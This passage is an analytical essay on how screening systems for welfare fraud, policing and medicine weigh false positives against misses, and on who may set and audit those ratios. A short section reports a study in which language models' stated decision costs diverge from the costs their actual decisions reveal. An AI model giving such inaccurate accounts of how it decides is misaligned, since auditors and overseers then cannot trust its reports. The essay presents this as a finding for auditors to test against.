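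But someone first has to choose what the model should predict. If the label is a court-ordered removal instead of abuse, or any overpayment instead of fraud, officials will get accurate probabilities of the wrong thing, and changing the threshold later can't fix that. Biddle (2020) argues more generally that designing predictive systems involves trade-offs that reflect values, much as human decisions do. His example in *On Predicting Recidivism* is software that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes.

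The cost ratio can also enter during training. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) gives the example of a bank that trains a model to approve or reject loans. A bank that values security penalises the model more for approving bad customers, while one that values growth penalises it more for rejecting good ones, so the same data produce two different models. Karaca concludes that Jeffrey's separation fails for models that engineers optimise for a purpose from the start.

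His example shows that values can enter at this stage, but not that they must, because the bank could train a model to estimate probabilities and apply its costs afterwards. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in machine learning*, also finds some of the arguments that algorithms must contain values too hasty, though he agrees that building algorithms in practice involves value judgements. One reason is that a model trained on limited data can't be equally accurate at every probability. An engineer who concentrates on accuracy near 13 percent is already assuming that officials will set the threshold there.

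Karaca partly agrees with Jeffrey about testing. He argues that once engineers have chosen the test data and a performance measure, they can count the model's errors without making any social judgement. He also treats the choice among common measures as free of social values, which is harder to accept. One of them, the F1 score, weights precision and the hit rate equally. An agency that considers a missed fraud seven times as bad as a false accusation has no reason to want that weighting.

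Rudner's point still applies in part to a calibrated probability. Suppose engineers check 500 claims that the model scored at 13 percent and find that 65 are fraudulent, as predicted. With a sample that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 16 percent. A threshold at that score could therefore treat one missed fraud as equal to as few as five false accusations or as many as nine. Whoever releases the model has judged that range narrow enough.

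Jeffrey's proposal is therefore good engineering practice, because it keeps the largest value judgement where officials can see and change it, though it doesn't remove the smaller ones. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, warns that looking for values only in the data and the final decisions overlooks the design choices in between. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that, for practical reasons, advising policy makers itself requires such judgements. But having to make a value judgement doesn't entitle an engineer to use her own values. Karaca tells modellers to adopt the values of the intended users, which in his example means the bank and not the loan applicants, who also suffer from the model's mistakes.

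### Who has a claim to decide?

Elected governments have the broadest claim to set the ratio. It divides harm among citizens, and no one can establish through technical training how many needless searches are worth one prevented attack. Voters can also remove a government that chooses badly, which they can't do to a software engineer. The claim is weaker where the people harmed can't vote, as with children and most immigrants in detention.

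Courts protect individuals whatever the majority wants, and they have long used their own thresholds, called standards of proof. *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) puts the ordinary American civil standard at more than 50 percent. For continental Europe, where the judge must be fully convinced, it cites 90, 95 and 99.8 percent. By the rule for the best threshold, the American standard implies that the two errors are equally bad, while 99.8 percent implies that wrongly ruling against someone is 499 times as bad as wrongly ruling in their favour.

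In the worked example, only 31 percent of the claimants the welfare agency flags at its higher threshold are fraudulent. That may be a good reason to investigate them, but a demand for repayment based on the flag alone would fail even the lowest of these standards. Courts can therefore let a government decide whom to check but require stronger evidence before it takes anyone's money. They are less suited to setting the whole ratio, because they hear only the cases people bring, and few people can sue over a fraud or an attack that screening missed. They can also fail the people they are supposed to protect, as the Dutch Council of State did during the years when it upheld all-or-nothing repayment.

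Legislatures often leave the details to professional agencies because the agencies usually know most about what each kind of error does to people. But agency staff have careers to protect, and an official who fears only one kind of error will weight it too heavily. An agency's claim to set the ratio is strongest when it has measured both kinds of error and must explain its choice to someone with no stake in it.

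Vendors have the weakest claim to set the ratio, yet they often do. London's police, for example, began using a face-matching threshold of 0.6 because it was the vendor's default. *Procurement as Policy* (2019), by the law and technology scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, explains how this happens in American agencies. An agency generally has to consult the public and give reasons that a court can review when it makes a rule, but when it buys software it follows purchasing procedures designed to get good value. The software may contain decisions about goals and acceptable risks that would have needed public consultation if the agency had written them as a rule. Mulligan and Bamberger propose that agencies treat such decisions as policy, bring in enough expertise to understand them, and buy systems whose value-laden settings officials can see and contest.

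Secrecy can make the problem worse. Biddle discusses *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a company's algorithm for predicting reoffending. Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing, with warnings about their limits, even though the company would not disclose how it calculated them. A defendant in that position can't find out how much weight the company gave to each kind of error.

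### How many false alarms do travellers accept?

The people affected by the errors have an obvious claim to be heard, but it is hard to ask them about false positive rates. Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) tried this in *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, using a vignette (a short invented scenario). In April 2023 they surveyed 1,550 adults in Finland, half about air travel and half about sea travel.

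In the scenario, a computer flagged some of 200 passengers, and police officers then examined their personal information. The officers found zero to four real criminals and one to 30 innocent people, with the numbers randomized for each respondent. Each respondent then chose between catching criminals, even if that meant more false alarms, and protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if that meant fewer alerts. If someone who had seen ten false alarms chose catching criminals, the researchers inferred that the person would accept more than ten, and if the person chose privacy, they inferred a limit below ten.

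From the combined answers, Wernick and colleagues estimated that people would accept false alarms for about 13 percent of air passengers and 11 percent of sea passengers. Women accepted about 29 percent more false alarms than men. The automated checks on European air passengers wrongly flagged about 0.5 percent in 2019, so respondents would tolerate a rate more than 20 times as high. At the rate they would tolerate, officials across the EU would have to examine about 140,000 people a day by hand.

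These figures are weak evidence of the ratio travellers would choose. Respondents' answers did not detectably depend on how many criminals the screening had caught. Someone weighing false alarms against missed criminals should accept more false alarms from a system that finds four criminals than from one that finds none, so the answers may measure a general attitude to screening. The survey also left out how many criminals the system missed. No respondent saw more than 30 false alarms, so the estimate for air travel lies near the top of the range tested.

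The setting probably raised the figures too. Finns have unusually high trust in the police, and only 2 percent of respondents described themselves as members of an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland. Wernick and colleagues suggest that people may think of false alarms as something that happens to others. In the scenario, a false alarm also meant only that an officer looked at someone's records and correctly cleared them. Real passengers would find it hard to give informed consent, because Finnish law keeps secret how the software works and EU countries don't have to report either error rate.

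### Whose intentions should the system follow?

AI researchers use "alignment" for the problem of making a system pursue the goals people intend. Whether a screening system is aligned depends on whose goals count. The agency running it may want one ratio, the law may have authorised another, and the people exposed to its errors might accept only a certain range if they understood the choice. When officials change the threshold and the software applies the new one, the ratio in practice matches what the operator wants, but it may no longer match what anyone authorised or what those affected would accept. Robodebt's software, for example, calculated debts as its designers intended, but the government had no lawful basis for demanding them.

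Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare alignment to contract law in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019). No employment contract can cover every situation. If an employer pays a worker for each box he carries across a room, and someone then puts a vase in the way, the worker will walk around it even though his contract doesn't mention vases. He fills the gap in the contract with what he knows the law and ordinary decency require. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

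Laws that authorise screening have similar gaps. Under the preamble to the EU directive on passenger records, screening criteria should keep the number of innocent people wrongly identified to a minimum. Taken literally, this would mean flagging nobody, so Parliament must have intended some balance that it did not state. An official who fills the gap is supposed to consider the law's purpose and people's rights, whereas a threshold is only the number someone entered. But officials can also fail to consider these things. Dutch officials had access to all the unwritten rules and still demanded all-or-nothing repayment.

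More careful instructions may not resolve every dispute. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Roel Dobbe, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Yonatan Mintz argue that disagreements about whether a system is safe are often too vague for mathematics alone to settle. People may lack information, use the same word for different things, or hold values that can't be compared on a common scale. Developers then need to give the people affected ways to object, both during design and after the system is in use.

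If there is no exact way to weigh a wrongful accusation against a missed fraud, many ratios may be reasonable. Suppose that, after public debate, most people in the welfare agency's country would find it defensible to accept anywhere from 3 to 20 false accusations to catch one more fraud. At 3, the agency would catch about 690 of its 2,000 frauds and flag about 810 honest people. At 20, it would catch about 1,420 and flag about 7,200. Experts can calculate these results but can't say which ratio is right, and elections are a reasonable way to choose one.

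### When voters want a different balance

Political pressure can improve a screening system. The ratio in use before a scandal may have come from a software default, a staffing limit or officials' fear of blame, none of which gives it special authority. AIDS activists forced American drug regulators to take into account the patients who were dying while they waited for treatment. Pandemic unemployment programmes lost at least $100 billion to fraud, and voters who demand stricter checks in response are asking the government to take a real loss seriously. If a scandal also shows that fraud is twice as common as officials believed, the best threshold for flagging a claim falls even if nobody's values have changed.

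The same reasoning supports demands for leniency. Parents in Cleveland had good grounds to object to their children being taken away, since courts sent most of them home, and so did Facebook users whose lawful posts Meta's filters removed. If a government loosens its checks after such complaints, the fact that the complainants organised does not by itself mean that it gave in to special pleading.

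However, political pressure depends on what people hear about. Heath detected a rise in removals only after heavy news coverage of a child's death, though a death is equally bad whether or not newspapers cover it. When voters hear about only one kind of error, their demands may reflect news coverage more than a considered view of how harmful each kind is.

A majority can also support a change that does more harm than good. After its fraud scandal, the welfare agency in the worked example caught 270 more frauds and flagged 2,580 more honest people. If each fraud costs $4,000 and the country has ten million taxpayers, the change saves $1.08 million, or about 11 cents per taxpayer. It does more harm than good if each wrongful flag does more than about $420 of damage, but even then nearly every taxpayer would be better off. Voters may care about strangers as well as their own money, but counting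 votes doesn't measure how badly each person is hurt.

### Testing whether a change is legitimate

A change to the ratio can be legitimate even if it is unwise, because voters are entitled to make mistakes. The reasons for letting voters decide suggest conditions a change should meet.

Someone with legal authority over the ratio should make any political change to it, because an agency acts on behalf of others and can't enlarge its own powers. A minister's wish is not enough to justify a change if the law requires more evidence than the new threshold does.

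The change should also be public, because voters can't judge or reverse a decision they don't know about. ICE's removal of "release" from its risk tool became widely known only a year later. Security agencies can reasonably keep their criteria secret, since an attacker would exploit them, but they could still publish error rates and the ratio they aim for. Kaivanto and Kwon doubt that public debate can reliably sustain explicit calculations of error costs. They regard the precautionary principle, which calls for action against serious threats before the science is certain, as a simpler substitute. Numbers of people may be easier to discuss than ratios, and Essex Police published figures for both kinds of error.

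Whoever changes the ratio should have evidence, or at least an honest estimate, of how the change will affect both false positives and false negatives, and should show it to those who approve the decision. A minister who promises to catch 270 more frauds should also tell the public how many more innocent people would be flagged. The estimate should also cover the groups most likely to be affected by the errors, since an average can hide much higher error rates for some people, as it did in British face matching.

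Finally, people should be able to undo the change and, as far as possible, its effects. A later government can raise the threshold again, but it can't give back a home that a family lost over a debt it didn't owe. This test favours responses that leave room for correction, such as giving a month's notice before stopping payments or visiting a child promptly before deciding whether to remove them. It does not always favour leniency, because misses can be just as irreversible when a child dies or a bomb goes off.

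The table applies these tests to changes in both directions.

| Change | Who authorised it | Public at the time? | Evidence on both errors? | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch office stops benefits on "reasonable" doubt, 2014 | Tax authority managers | No | No | Often only after years |
| Australia starts Robodebt, 2015 | Cabinet, without a lawful basis | Savings yes, legal flaw no | No | Refunds came years later |
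| British police lower the face-matching threshold again, 2024 | Police chiefs | No | Laboratory tests, but no count of true leads | Seldom, as few people learn of a false match |
| HMRC moves its employment check, 2025 | A staff workshop | No | Only for the old procedure | Mostly, through backdated payments |
| Meta raises its filters' thresholds, 2025 | Its chief executive | Yes | Estimate of wrongful removals, no count of misses | Partly, by removing posts later |

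None of these changes passes every test, and some decisions that reduced false positives also did badly on them. British police chiefs were as secretive about raising their face-matching threshold in September 2024 as they were about lowering it a month later. The Dutch cabinet compensated parents without testing its assumption about the missing letters.

In an emergency, a government may have to act before it has good evidence. Congress did so openly and with clear authority when it created pandemic unemployment aid, but the loose checks on applicants lasted most of a year. An early expiry date for those rules would have made Congress reconsider the balance once the first losses appeared.

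Officials could also use these tests as an excuse never to change the ratio. If a new ratio needs legal authority, publicity and evidence while the existing one needs none, they can defend a vendor's default indefinitely. The existing ratio should have to pass the same tests, even if no one deliberately chose it.

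## How can an outsider work out which costs a system is using?

Few agencies state the error-cost ratio they use, and nobody can test a ratio without knowing it. According to Scurich, airport security officials rely on implicit assumptions about the trade-off that some of the people affected might not accept. An outsider with the right records can often calculate the implied cost ratio, which is the one that would make the agency's actual threshold the best choice.

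The calculation runs the rule for the best threshold backwards. If p is the probability that a case exactly at the threshold is a true case, then

implied cost ratio = C_FN / C_FP = (1 − p) / p

A threshold of 10 percent implies that one miss is as bad as nine false positives. At 20 percent, one miss is as bad as four false positives, and at 50 percent the two errors count equally.

### Why precision gives the wrong answer

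The welfare agency that screens 100,000 claims flags those that score above 2. If its software gives calibrated probabilities, an outsider can read p at that cutoff directly. It is 13 percent, so the cutoff implies that one missed fraud is as bad as 6.6 false accusations. If the software gives only raw scores, an auditor can investigate claims just above and just below the cutoff. About 560 claims score between 2.0 and 2.1, and 80 of them (14 percent) are fraudulent. About 665 score between 1.9 and 2.0, and 80 of them (12 percent) are fraudulent. The two bands give ratios of 6.0 and 7.3, and the true ratio of 6.6 lies between them.

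Agencies are more likely to publish precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, but it makes an agency look more reluctant to accuse people than it is, as long as higher scores mean higher probabilities of fraud. Here precision is 31 percent, which would suggest a ratio of only 2.2. But many of those frauds scored far above the threshold of 2, and the agency would have flagged them under almost any ratio. An outsider can tell how weak a suspicion the agency was willing to act on only from the cases at the threshold. After the fraud scandal, when the agency lowers its threshold to 1.65, precision suggests a ratio of 3.8, but the true implied ratio is 13.3.

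The figure of 2.2 is the ratio at which the whole programme breaks even, so anyone who thinks a missed fraud is less than 2.2 times as bad as a false accusation should prefer no screening. Where an agency acts on a list without scores, an outsider may be able to calculate only a minimum of this kind. In its first rollout, HMRC suspended about 1.6 eligible families for each ineligible claimant. To defend that result, it would have to treat a missed ineligible claimant as at least 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful suspension.

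A rejected proposal can put an upper limit on how many extra false alerts an operator would accept to find one more person. Essex Police turned down a lower face-matching threshold. If one passer-by in 1,000 were on the watchlist, that threshold would have produced about 135 extra false alerts for each extra person found, which implies that the force would accept fewer than 135.

The implied ratio compares the gains from getting each kind of case right, so it can differ from the ratio of the error costs. Kaivanto and Steel use 1991 estimates for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159 and a detected case $4,361, so detecting a case saved $1,798. A false positive cost $168 and a correct all-clear $63, so correctly clearing a patient saved $105. The ratio that sets the threshold is therefore about 17, although a missed case cost about 37 times as much as a false positive. An outsider who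 inferred the 17 from a clinic's threshold could not work out the four separate costs from it.

### Working from published error rates

When an agency won't release individual scores, signal detection theory offers another route. The welfare agency catches 50 percent of frauds and flags 2.3 percent of honest claims, which correspond to 0 and −2 on the normal curve. From those two positions, an outsider can calculate β, the likelihood ratio at the agency's threshold:

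β = e^((z(false-alarm rate)² − z(hit rate)²) / 2) = e² ≈ 7.4

If the two errors were equally bad, the best β would equal the odds against fraud, 49 to 1. Dividing 49 by 7.4 gives the implied ratio of 6.6 again.

In *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, Herzog (2016) proposed comparing these two thresholds for policy analysis and called the result the benefits–harms ratio. He applied it to 28 emergency physicians from an earlier study of trauma triage. With the most extreme tenth left out, their ratios ranged from 16 to 45, so a patient's balance of risks depended heavily on which physician was on duty. Some of that spread may be noise, since a limited number of decisions gives only a rough estimate of anyone's threshold.

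This method relies on assumptions that investigating marginal cases does not. If fraud is half as common as the auditor believes, the implied ratio doubles. Mumpower and McClelland's figure of 60 for referrals of Black children was fragile for a similar reason. The implied ratio also depends on the shape of the score distributions. If the scores of fraudulent claims were spread one and a half times as widely as those of honest claims, the same two error rates would imply a ratio of about 10.

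Discrimination also affects what a given false-alarm rate implies about costs. Kaivanto and Steel examine the convention in many sciences of accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when a hypothesis is false. If half of all tested hypotheses are true and the evidence has a d′ of 2, the convention implies that a false positive is 3.6 times as bad as a miss. If d′ is 0.2, the figure is 1.4. A field that applies the same 5 percent to every question therefore weighs the two errors differently depending on how discriminating the evidence is.

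### Decision curves

Medical researchers use a related method to decide whether a test is worth adopting. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, started from the idea that the probability at which a patient would choose treatment indicates how she weighs the two errors. Their measure, net benefit, converts false positives into the same units as true ones:

net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × p / (1 − p)

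Here N is the number of people tested and p is the threshold probability.

*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes 100 men with a raised marker for prostate cancer, of whom 25 have a dangerous tumour. Biopsying all of them would find the 25 cancers but put 75 men through a needless procedure. Biopsying only those who test positive on a second blood test would find 22 of the cancers, with 50 needless biopsies. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10 percent and a ratio of nine. For him, the net benefit per 100 men is 16.7 for biopsying everyone and 16.4 for using the blood test, so he should skip the blood test. At a threshold of 20 percent, the blood test has the higher net benefit, 9.5 compared with 6.25.

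A decision curve plots the net benefit of each option across a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest labelling the horizontal axis "preference", because each threshold reflects a view of how bad false positives are relative to false negatives.

An outsider can start from the agency's choice and work out which preferences would make it the best option available. Researchers normally work in the other direction, choosing the preference first and then looking for the best test. The blood test misses three more cancers but spares 25 men a biopsy, so a hospital that adopts it has an implied ratio below 25/3, or 8.3. If the welfare agency chose its threshold of 2 after considering only a threshold of 1 and no screening, its ratio must lie between 2.2 and 19.5. The method needs only the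 number of hits and false positives under each option, and the range narrows as the agency considers more options.

It also assumes that people act on their preferences. Vickers and colleagues mention an anxious doctor who recommends a biopsy even though the predicted risk is low. A hospital's official threshold would reveal little about her decisions.

Some medical studies already publish the figures an outsider would need. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, a 2026 study of heart patients, reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at thresholds of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 percent. If a welfare agency published a similar table, anyone could see what it had given up by choosing one threshold over another.

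### Separating skill from preferences

Two officials who flag different numbers of people may hold the same view of the costs. Gentzkow, Chan and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists looking for pneumonia on chest X-rays. According to Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill*, the data covered 5.5 million X-rays from emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which treats US military veterans. Patients reached radiologists more or less at random, so each radiologist saw a similar mix of patients.

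The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also tended to miss more cases. If the radiologists had been equally skilled and had differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed it more often would have missed fewer, so they were worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones.

A difference in skill can look like a difference in preference. Suppose 20 percent of patients are ill, and two readers both regard a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The better reader has a d′ of 2 and the weaker one a d′ of 1. If each chooses the best threshold for her ability, the better reader flags 42 percent of patients and misses 7 percent of the sick ones, while the weaker reader flags 71 percent and misses 8 percent. Someone who compared only the flag rates would wrongly conclude that the weaker reader was far more worried about misses.

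The distinction affects what a manager should do. If the hospital ordered the weaker reader to flag only 42 percent of patients, she would miss 27 percent of the sick, and her patients would be worse off by the values both readers share. Microeconomic Insights makes the general point that aligning thresholds helps when people weigh the errors differently but can do harm when they differ in skill.

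Skill in this sense includes equipment and effort. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) models physicians who treat suspected urinary tract infections. Some look more closely at a patient's history, and some have the equipment and training to examine a sample under a microscope. A fraud officer without access to payroll records would likewise count as less skilled, even if she was very able.

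*Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (2026) found a similar pattern among six examiners who judged from ultrasound images whether salivary gland tumours were malignant. Their d′ ranged from 0.83 to 2.52, and the two with the lowest d′ were also the most inclined to call a tumour malignant. With only six examiners, that could be a coincidence.

### Inferring the ratio from decisions alone

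Caseworkers who use their own judgement have no visible score or threshold. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses how to use inverse decision theory to infer the costs they apply, an approach earlier researchers had proposed for doctors' treatment decisions. The observer works out the probability that each case is a true one, then infers the cost ratio from the probability at which decisions switch from "pass" to "flag".

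The method works only if the decision-maker faces doubtful cases. An official's decision about whether to quarantine a traveller with some symptoms and no test result shows how she weighs public health against freedom of movement. Her decision to release a traveller whom a perfect test has cleared doesn't, because any official would do the same. Laidlaw and Russell prove that when every case is clear, no amount of data can identify the ratio.

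They also calculate how many decisions are enough. To find the switching probability to within ε, with a chance of at most δ of being further out, an observer needs about

ln(2/δ) / (p_c × ε)

randomly chosen decisions, where p_c measures how densely cases cluster around the switching point. In the welfare example, about 1,500 decisions would place the threshold within one percentage point of 13 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The implied ratio would then lie between about 6.1 and 7.3.

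The decision-maker need not use all the available evidence. A hurried doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows that, she can calculate the probability of illness from those two facts and find the doctor's threshold as before. If she doesn't know which facts the doctor uses, she can still recover the ratio under some further conditions, but she needs many more decisions. Laidlaw and Russell also suggest estimating the ratio separately for different groups, such as patients with and without insurance, to test whether a doctor treats the same error as less serious for one group.

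Their main assumption is that the observer knows the true probability for every kind of case, including cases the official passed. They admit that this is rarely true in practice.

### Asking a language model about its costs

A language model that makes screening decisions can also describe the costs it is using, but the description may be wrong. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2025, one at two settings, on four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked each model for the probability that a patient was ill and, separately, for a decision, with the option to defer. They then estimated the costs that best explained the decisions.

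The fitted costs accounted for 61 to 82 percent of the decisions. The costs the models reported for the task in general accounted for only 24 to 58 percent, and tended to overstate how much more weight the models gave to a miss than to a false positive. Adding a probability to the instructions changed the fitted ratios substantially and made the models more likely to decide, so an auditor should test a model with the exact instructions the agency uses.

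The auditor also needs a trustworthy probability from the model. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) developed tests of whether a model's stated probabilities fit its decisions. In their later work on small models, Yamin and colleagues found that the stated probabilities changed when the question mentioned costs, even though the evidence was the same. If the auditor asks for a probability and a decision together, they may mistake a change in one for a change in the other. It is safer to ask for the probability in a separate conversation that doesn't mention costs.

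### Why did the number of flags jump?

Suppose the welfare agency flags 3,230 of 100,000 claims one year and about 6,080 of 100,000 the next. The agency may have lowered its threshold to 1.65, fraud may have become four times as common, or a faulty data source may have made the scores noisier. The table shows what the agency's figures would look like under each explanation.

| | Before | Lower threshold | More fraud | Noisier scores |
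|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 3,230 | 6,080 | 6,080 | 6,080 |
| Share of frauds caught | 50% | 64% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of honest claims flagged | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 5.2% |
| Precision | 31% | 21% | 66% | 16% |
| Share fraudulent at the threshold | 13% | 7% | 39% | 7% |
| d′ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Implied cost ratio | 6.6 | 13.3 | 1.6 | 13 |

If fraud has increased, precision rises and the two error rates stay the same. A lower threshold and noisier scores are harder to tell apart, because both double the implied ratio and reduce precision. But a lower threshold catches more frauds, while noisier scores flag more honest people without catching more frauds. HMRC's rollout resembled the last column, because moving the employment check removed useful evidence before the suspensions.

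An auditor can narrow down the causes of a rise in flags by running a fixed set of old claims through the current system. If the system flags more of them than it did before, using the same stored data, someone has changed the model or the threshold, and the settings file should show which. If it flags the same ones, the auditor can fetch the data for those claims again from today's sources. Extra flags then point to a faulty source. If there are still none, the claims being submitted have probably changed, and investigating a random sample of new ones will show whether fraud has become more common.

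Different base rates can distort comparisons between places as well as between years. Kaivanto and Steel take a 1971 estimate that one missed case of tuberculosis is as bad as 400 false positives and apply it to three countries, using a test with a d′ of 1. The best threshold wrongly flags 1.6 percent of healthy people in the United States, 10 percent in Romania and 78 percent in Zambia, where the disease was much more common. Someone who saw only those rates might think Zambian doctors cared less about false alarms, although all three thresholds are calculated from the same ratio.

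### What to request from the agency

To calculate the ratio and explain any change in it, an auditor should ask for:

- the date, score, decision and outcome of every case, or at least counts in narrow bands of score on both sides of the threshold;
- the results of full investigations of randomly chosen cases that the system passed;
- every threshold, model version and data source the agency has used, with dates;
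- the number of cases staff could handle in each period, and how managers dealt with the rest;
- the definition of a true case, and the number of findings that rest on a confession, a document or a failure to reply;
- the number of cases still open or under appeal;
- the same figures for each group that the errors might affect differently.

Agencies are least likely to have the random sample of passed cases, because checking it takes staff away from cases that look more promising. The sample also has to be fairly large. The welfare agency passes about 96,800 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. If investigators checked 1,000 of the passed claims at random and found ten frauds, the plausible range for the total number missed would be 460 to 1,780. Extra checks just below the threshold give more information about the ratio for the same effort, but they can't show how much fraud the system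 misses overall.

### Where the inference can go wrong

Most agencies learn the truth only about cases on one side of the threshold. An auditor can estimate p just above the threshold from a fraud office's records, even if nobody has counted the frauds it missed. ICE never learns whether the people it detains would have attended their hearings, so an auditor would have to use the released people with the highest risk scores. Officers may have released them for reasons the score leaves out, such as a sick child at home, in which case they were probably lower-risk than detainees with the same score.

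Errors in the agency's own findings can also distort the result. Suppose that 30 percent of honest claimants never open the letter telling them they are under suspicion, and that the agency records everyone who fails to reply as a fraudster. Among claims at the threshold, the recorded share of fraud rises from 13 to 39 percent, and the implied ratio falls from 6.6 to 1.6. The agency then appears much more careful about false accusations than it is. Independently re-examining a sample of its findings, as in Michigan's review of its automatic fraud decisions, would correct this.

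A staffing limit can look like a judgement about costs, as when the finance ministry's cut roughly halved the welfare agency's implied ratio. An auditor can recognise such a limit if the number of flags stays close to the number of cases staff can handle while the threshold changes. The implied ratio is then a minimum, because the agency would flag more people if it had the staff.

Even an accurate ratio doesn't prove what officials intended. Kaivanto and Steel describe implied values as a rational reconstruction, meaning the values that would justify a threshold if someone held them. The people who set the threshold may have followed habit or a software default.

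Officials may also have been wrong about their error rates, as the Dutch officials may have been when they assumed that 80 percent of the parents in a group were cheating. An auditor should calculate the cost ratio twice, once with the measured error rates and once with the rates officials believed at the time. If the ratio looks indefensible only with the measured rates, correcting the officials' figures may change the threshold without any argument about values.

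## How can error costs be written down and kept from changing unnoticed?

If an agency writes down its error-cost ratio, outsiders don't have to infer it and staff can check the software against it. The document can be short. It first describes the harm each kind of error does and who suffers it, since the ratio is based on those harms. It then gives a range for the ratio, with reasons, followed by the threshold that results and the checks staff make before acting on a flag. It also includes analysts' estimates of how many errors of each kind to expect in a year. A named person approves the document, which ends with a list of events that would prompt a review.

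The entry below is for the invented welfare agency, which screens 100,000 claims a year. Two percent of the claims are fraudulent, and the scores have a d′ of 2.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm from a missed fraud | Taxpayers lose $4,000 on average, after deducting what an investigation would have cost. |
| Harm from a false positive | The investigation costs $150 in staff time. The claimant loses time and sleep, which the agency values at $250 to $650. |
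| Ratio | One missed fraud is as bad as 5 to 10 false positives. The minister chose 7. |
| Threshold | The system flags claims with a fraud probability above 12.5 percent, which is a score of 1.97. |
| Checks | An officer looks at payroll records, then telephones the claimant. Payments continue until the officer decides. Failing to reply is not evidence of fraud. |
| Expected results per year | Investigators examine 3,400 claims. They catch 1,020 frauds and investigate 2,380 honest people. The system misses 980 frauds. |
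| Approval | Maria Lind, minister for benefits, 3 March 2026. |
| Review | After a year, or sooner if the system flags fewer than 760 or more than 940 claims in a quarter, if precision leaves the range of 25 to 35 percent, or if anyone wants to change an item above. |

The harm estimates leave the minister a choice. At a ratio of 5, the agency would catch about 890 frauds and flag 1,580 honest people. At 10, it would catch 1,160 and flag 3,560.

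The agency expects about 850 flags a quarter, and the limits are wide enough that chance alone would rarely take the number outside them. If someone quietly changed the ratio from 7 to 8 while the claims stayed the same, the chance of an alarm in the first quarter would be about three in four.

### Finding a defensible ratio

An agency can ask experts for a ratio, survey the people affected, add up the costs in money or borrow a standard from the law. These methods can give very different answers.

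In a typical expert panel, each member privately states how many needless investigations would be worth one more detected fraud. They then see the spread of answers and may revise their own. Caseworkers and welfare advisers know about consequences that a minister may never have seen, but experienced people can still disagree. The decisions of Herzog's emergency physicians implied very different ratios, and averaging a panel's answers would hide such disagreement.

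A survey can offer people a concrete choice instead of asking for a ratio. For example, respondents could choose between catching 890 frauds while investigating 1,580 honest people, and catching 1,160 while investigating 3,560. Anyone who prefers the second option accepts at least seven more false positives for each additional fraud caught. The survey should also vary the number of frauds to test whether it affects respondents' choices. The Finnish travellers apparently didn't take the number of criminals caught into account.

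Stating error costs in dollars forces the agency to say whose losses it counts. If the welfare agency counted only its own $150 of staff time, one missed fraud would be as bad as 27 false positives. It would then flag about 9,400 honest people, four times as many as under the minister's ratio. The claimant's time and distress are the hardest losses to price, so an analyst under pressure to find savings can most easily leave them out.

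Legal standards of proof suit the decision to demand repayment better than the earlier decision to investigate. If the agency applied even the American civil standard, a probability of more than 50 percent, to its flags, it would miss most frauds. An investigation does much less harm than a demand for repayment, so it can reasonably start from weaker evidence. The agency should therefore write down one error-cost ratio for opening an investigation and another for taking money back.

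Research on jurors shows that even one person can give conflicting answers about how bad each kind of error is. People asked how sure a juror should be before convicting typically say around 90 percent. When researchers instead ask them to rate how good or bad it would be to convict or acquit a guilty or an innocent defendant, the best threshold calculated from those ratings is often between 50 and 60 percent. The first answer implies that a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, while the second implies that they are nearly equally bad. An agency should therefore use more than one method and record all the answers, including those the minister rejected.

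### Controlling changes

Programmers use version control, which records every change to a program, who made it and when. In a screening system, the record should also cover settings and working practices that shift the balance of errors, such as the threshold, the definition of fraud in the training data, the order of the checks, what happens when nobody replies and the number of investigators. HMRC's child benefit scheme went wrong after changes to the order of its checks and the period its data covered, and a record of thresholds alone would have included neither change.

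The agency can enforce the record by blocking any new version of the software until the person who approved the ratio signs off on it. Before she does, analysts run a stored set of old claims through the current and new versions and show her how many claims change sides of the threshold. Staffing needs a separate rule, because a finance ministry can cut investigators without changing the software. That rule could require the budget office to report how a cut would affect both kinds of error before the cut is made.

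A material change also calls for a new pilot. If precision is 30 percent, as expected, a pilot of 300 flagged claims, about a month's worth, would let the agency estimate it to within about five percentage points. That is enough to detect a fall to 20 percent, provided the agency waits until it has closed nearly all the cases and runs the pilot with the staff who will do the work later.

Testing the model alone would miss errors that staff introduce. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) argues that pilots and audits of anti-fraud systems should examine how people use the scores. Examiners may rely too heavily on a score or look mainly for familiar kinds of fraud. At the invented agency's threshold, seven out of eight flagged people are honest, so an officer who treats a flag as a sign of guilt will usually be wrong.

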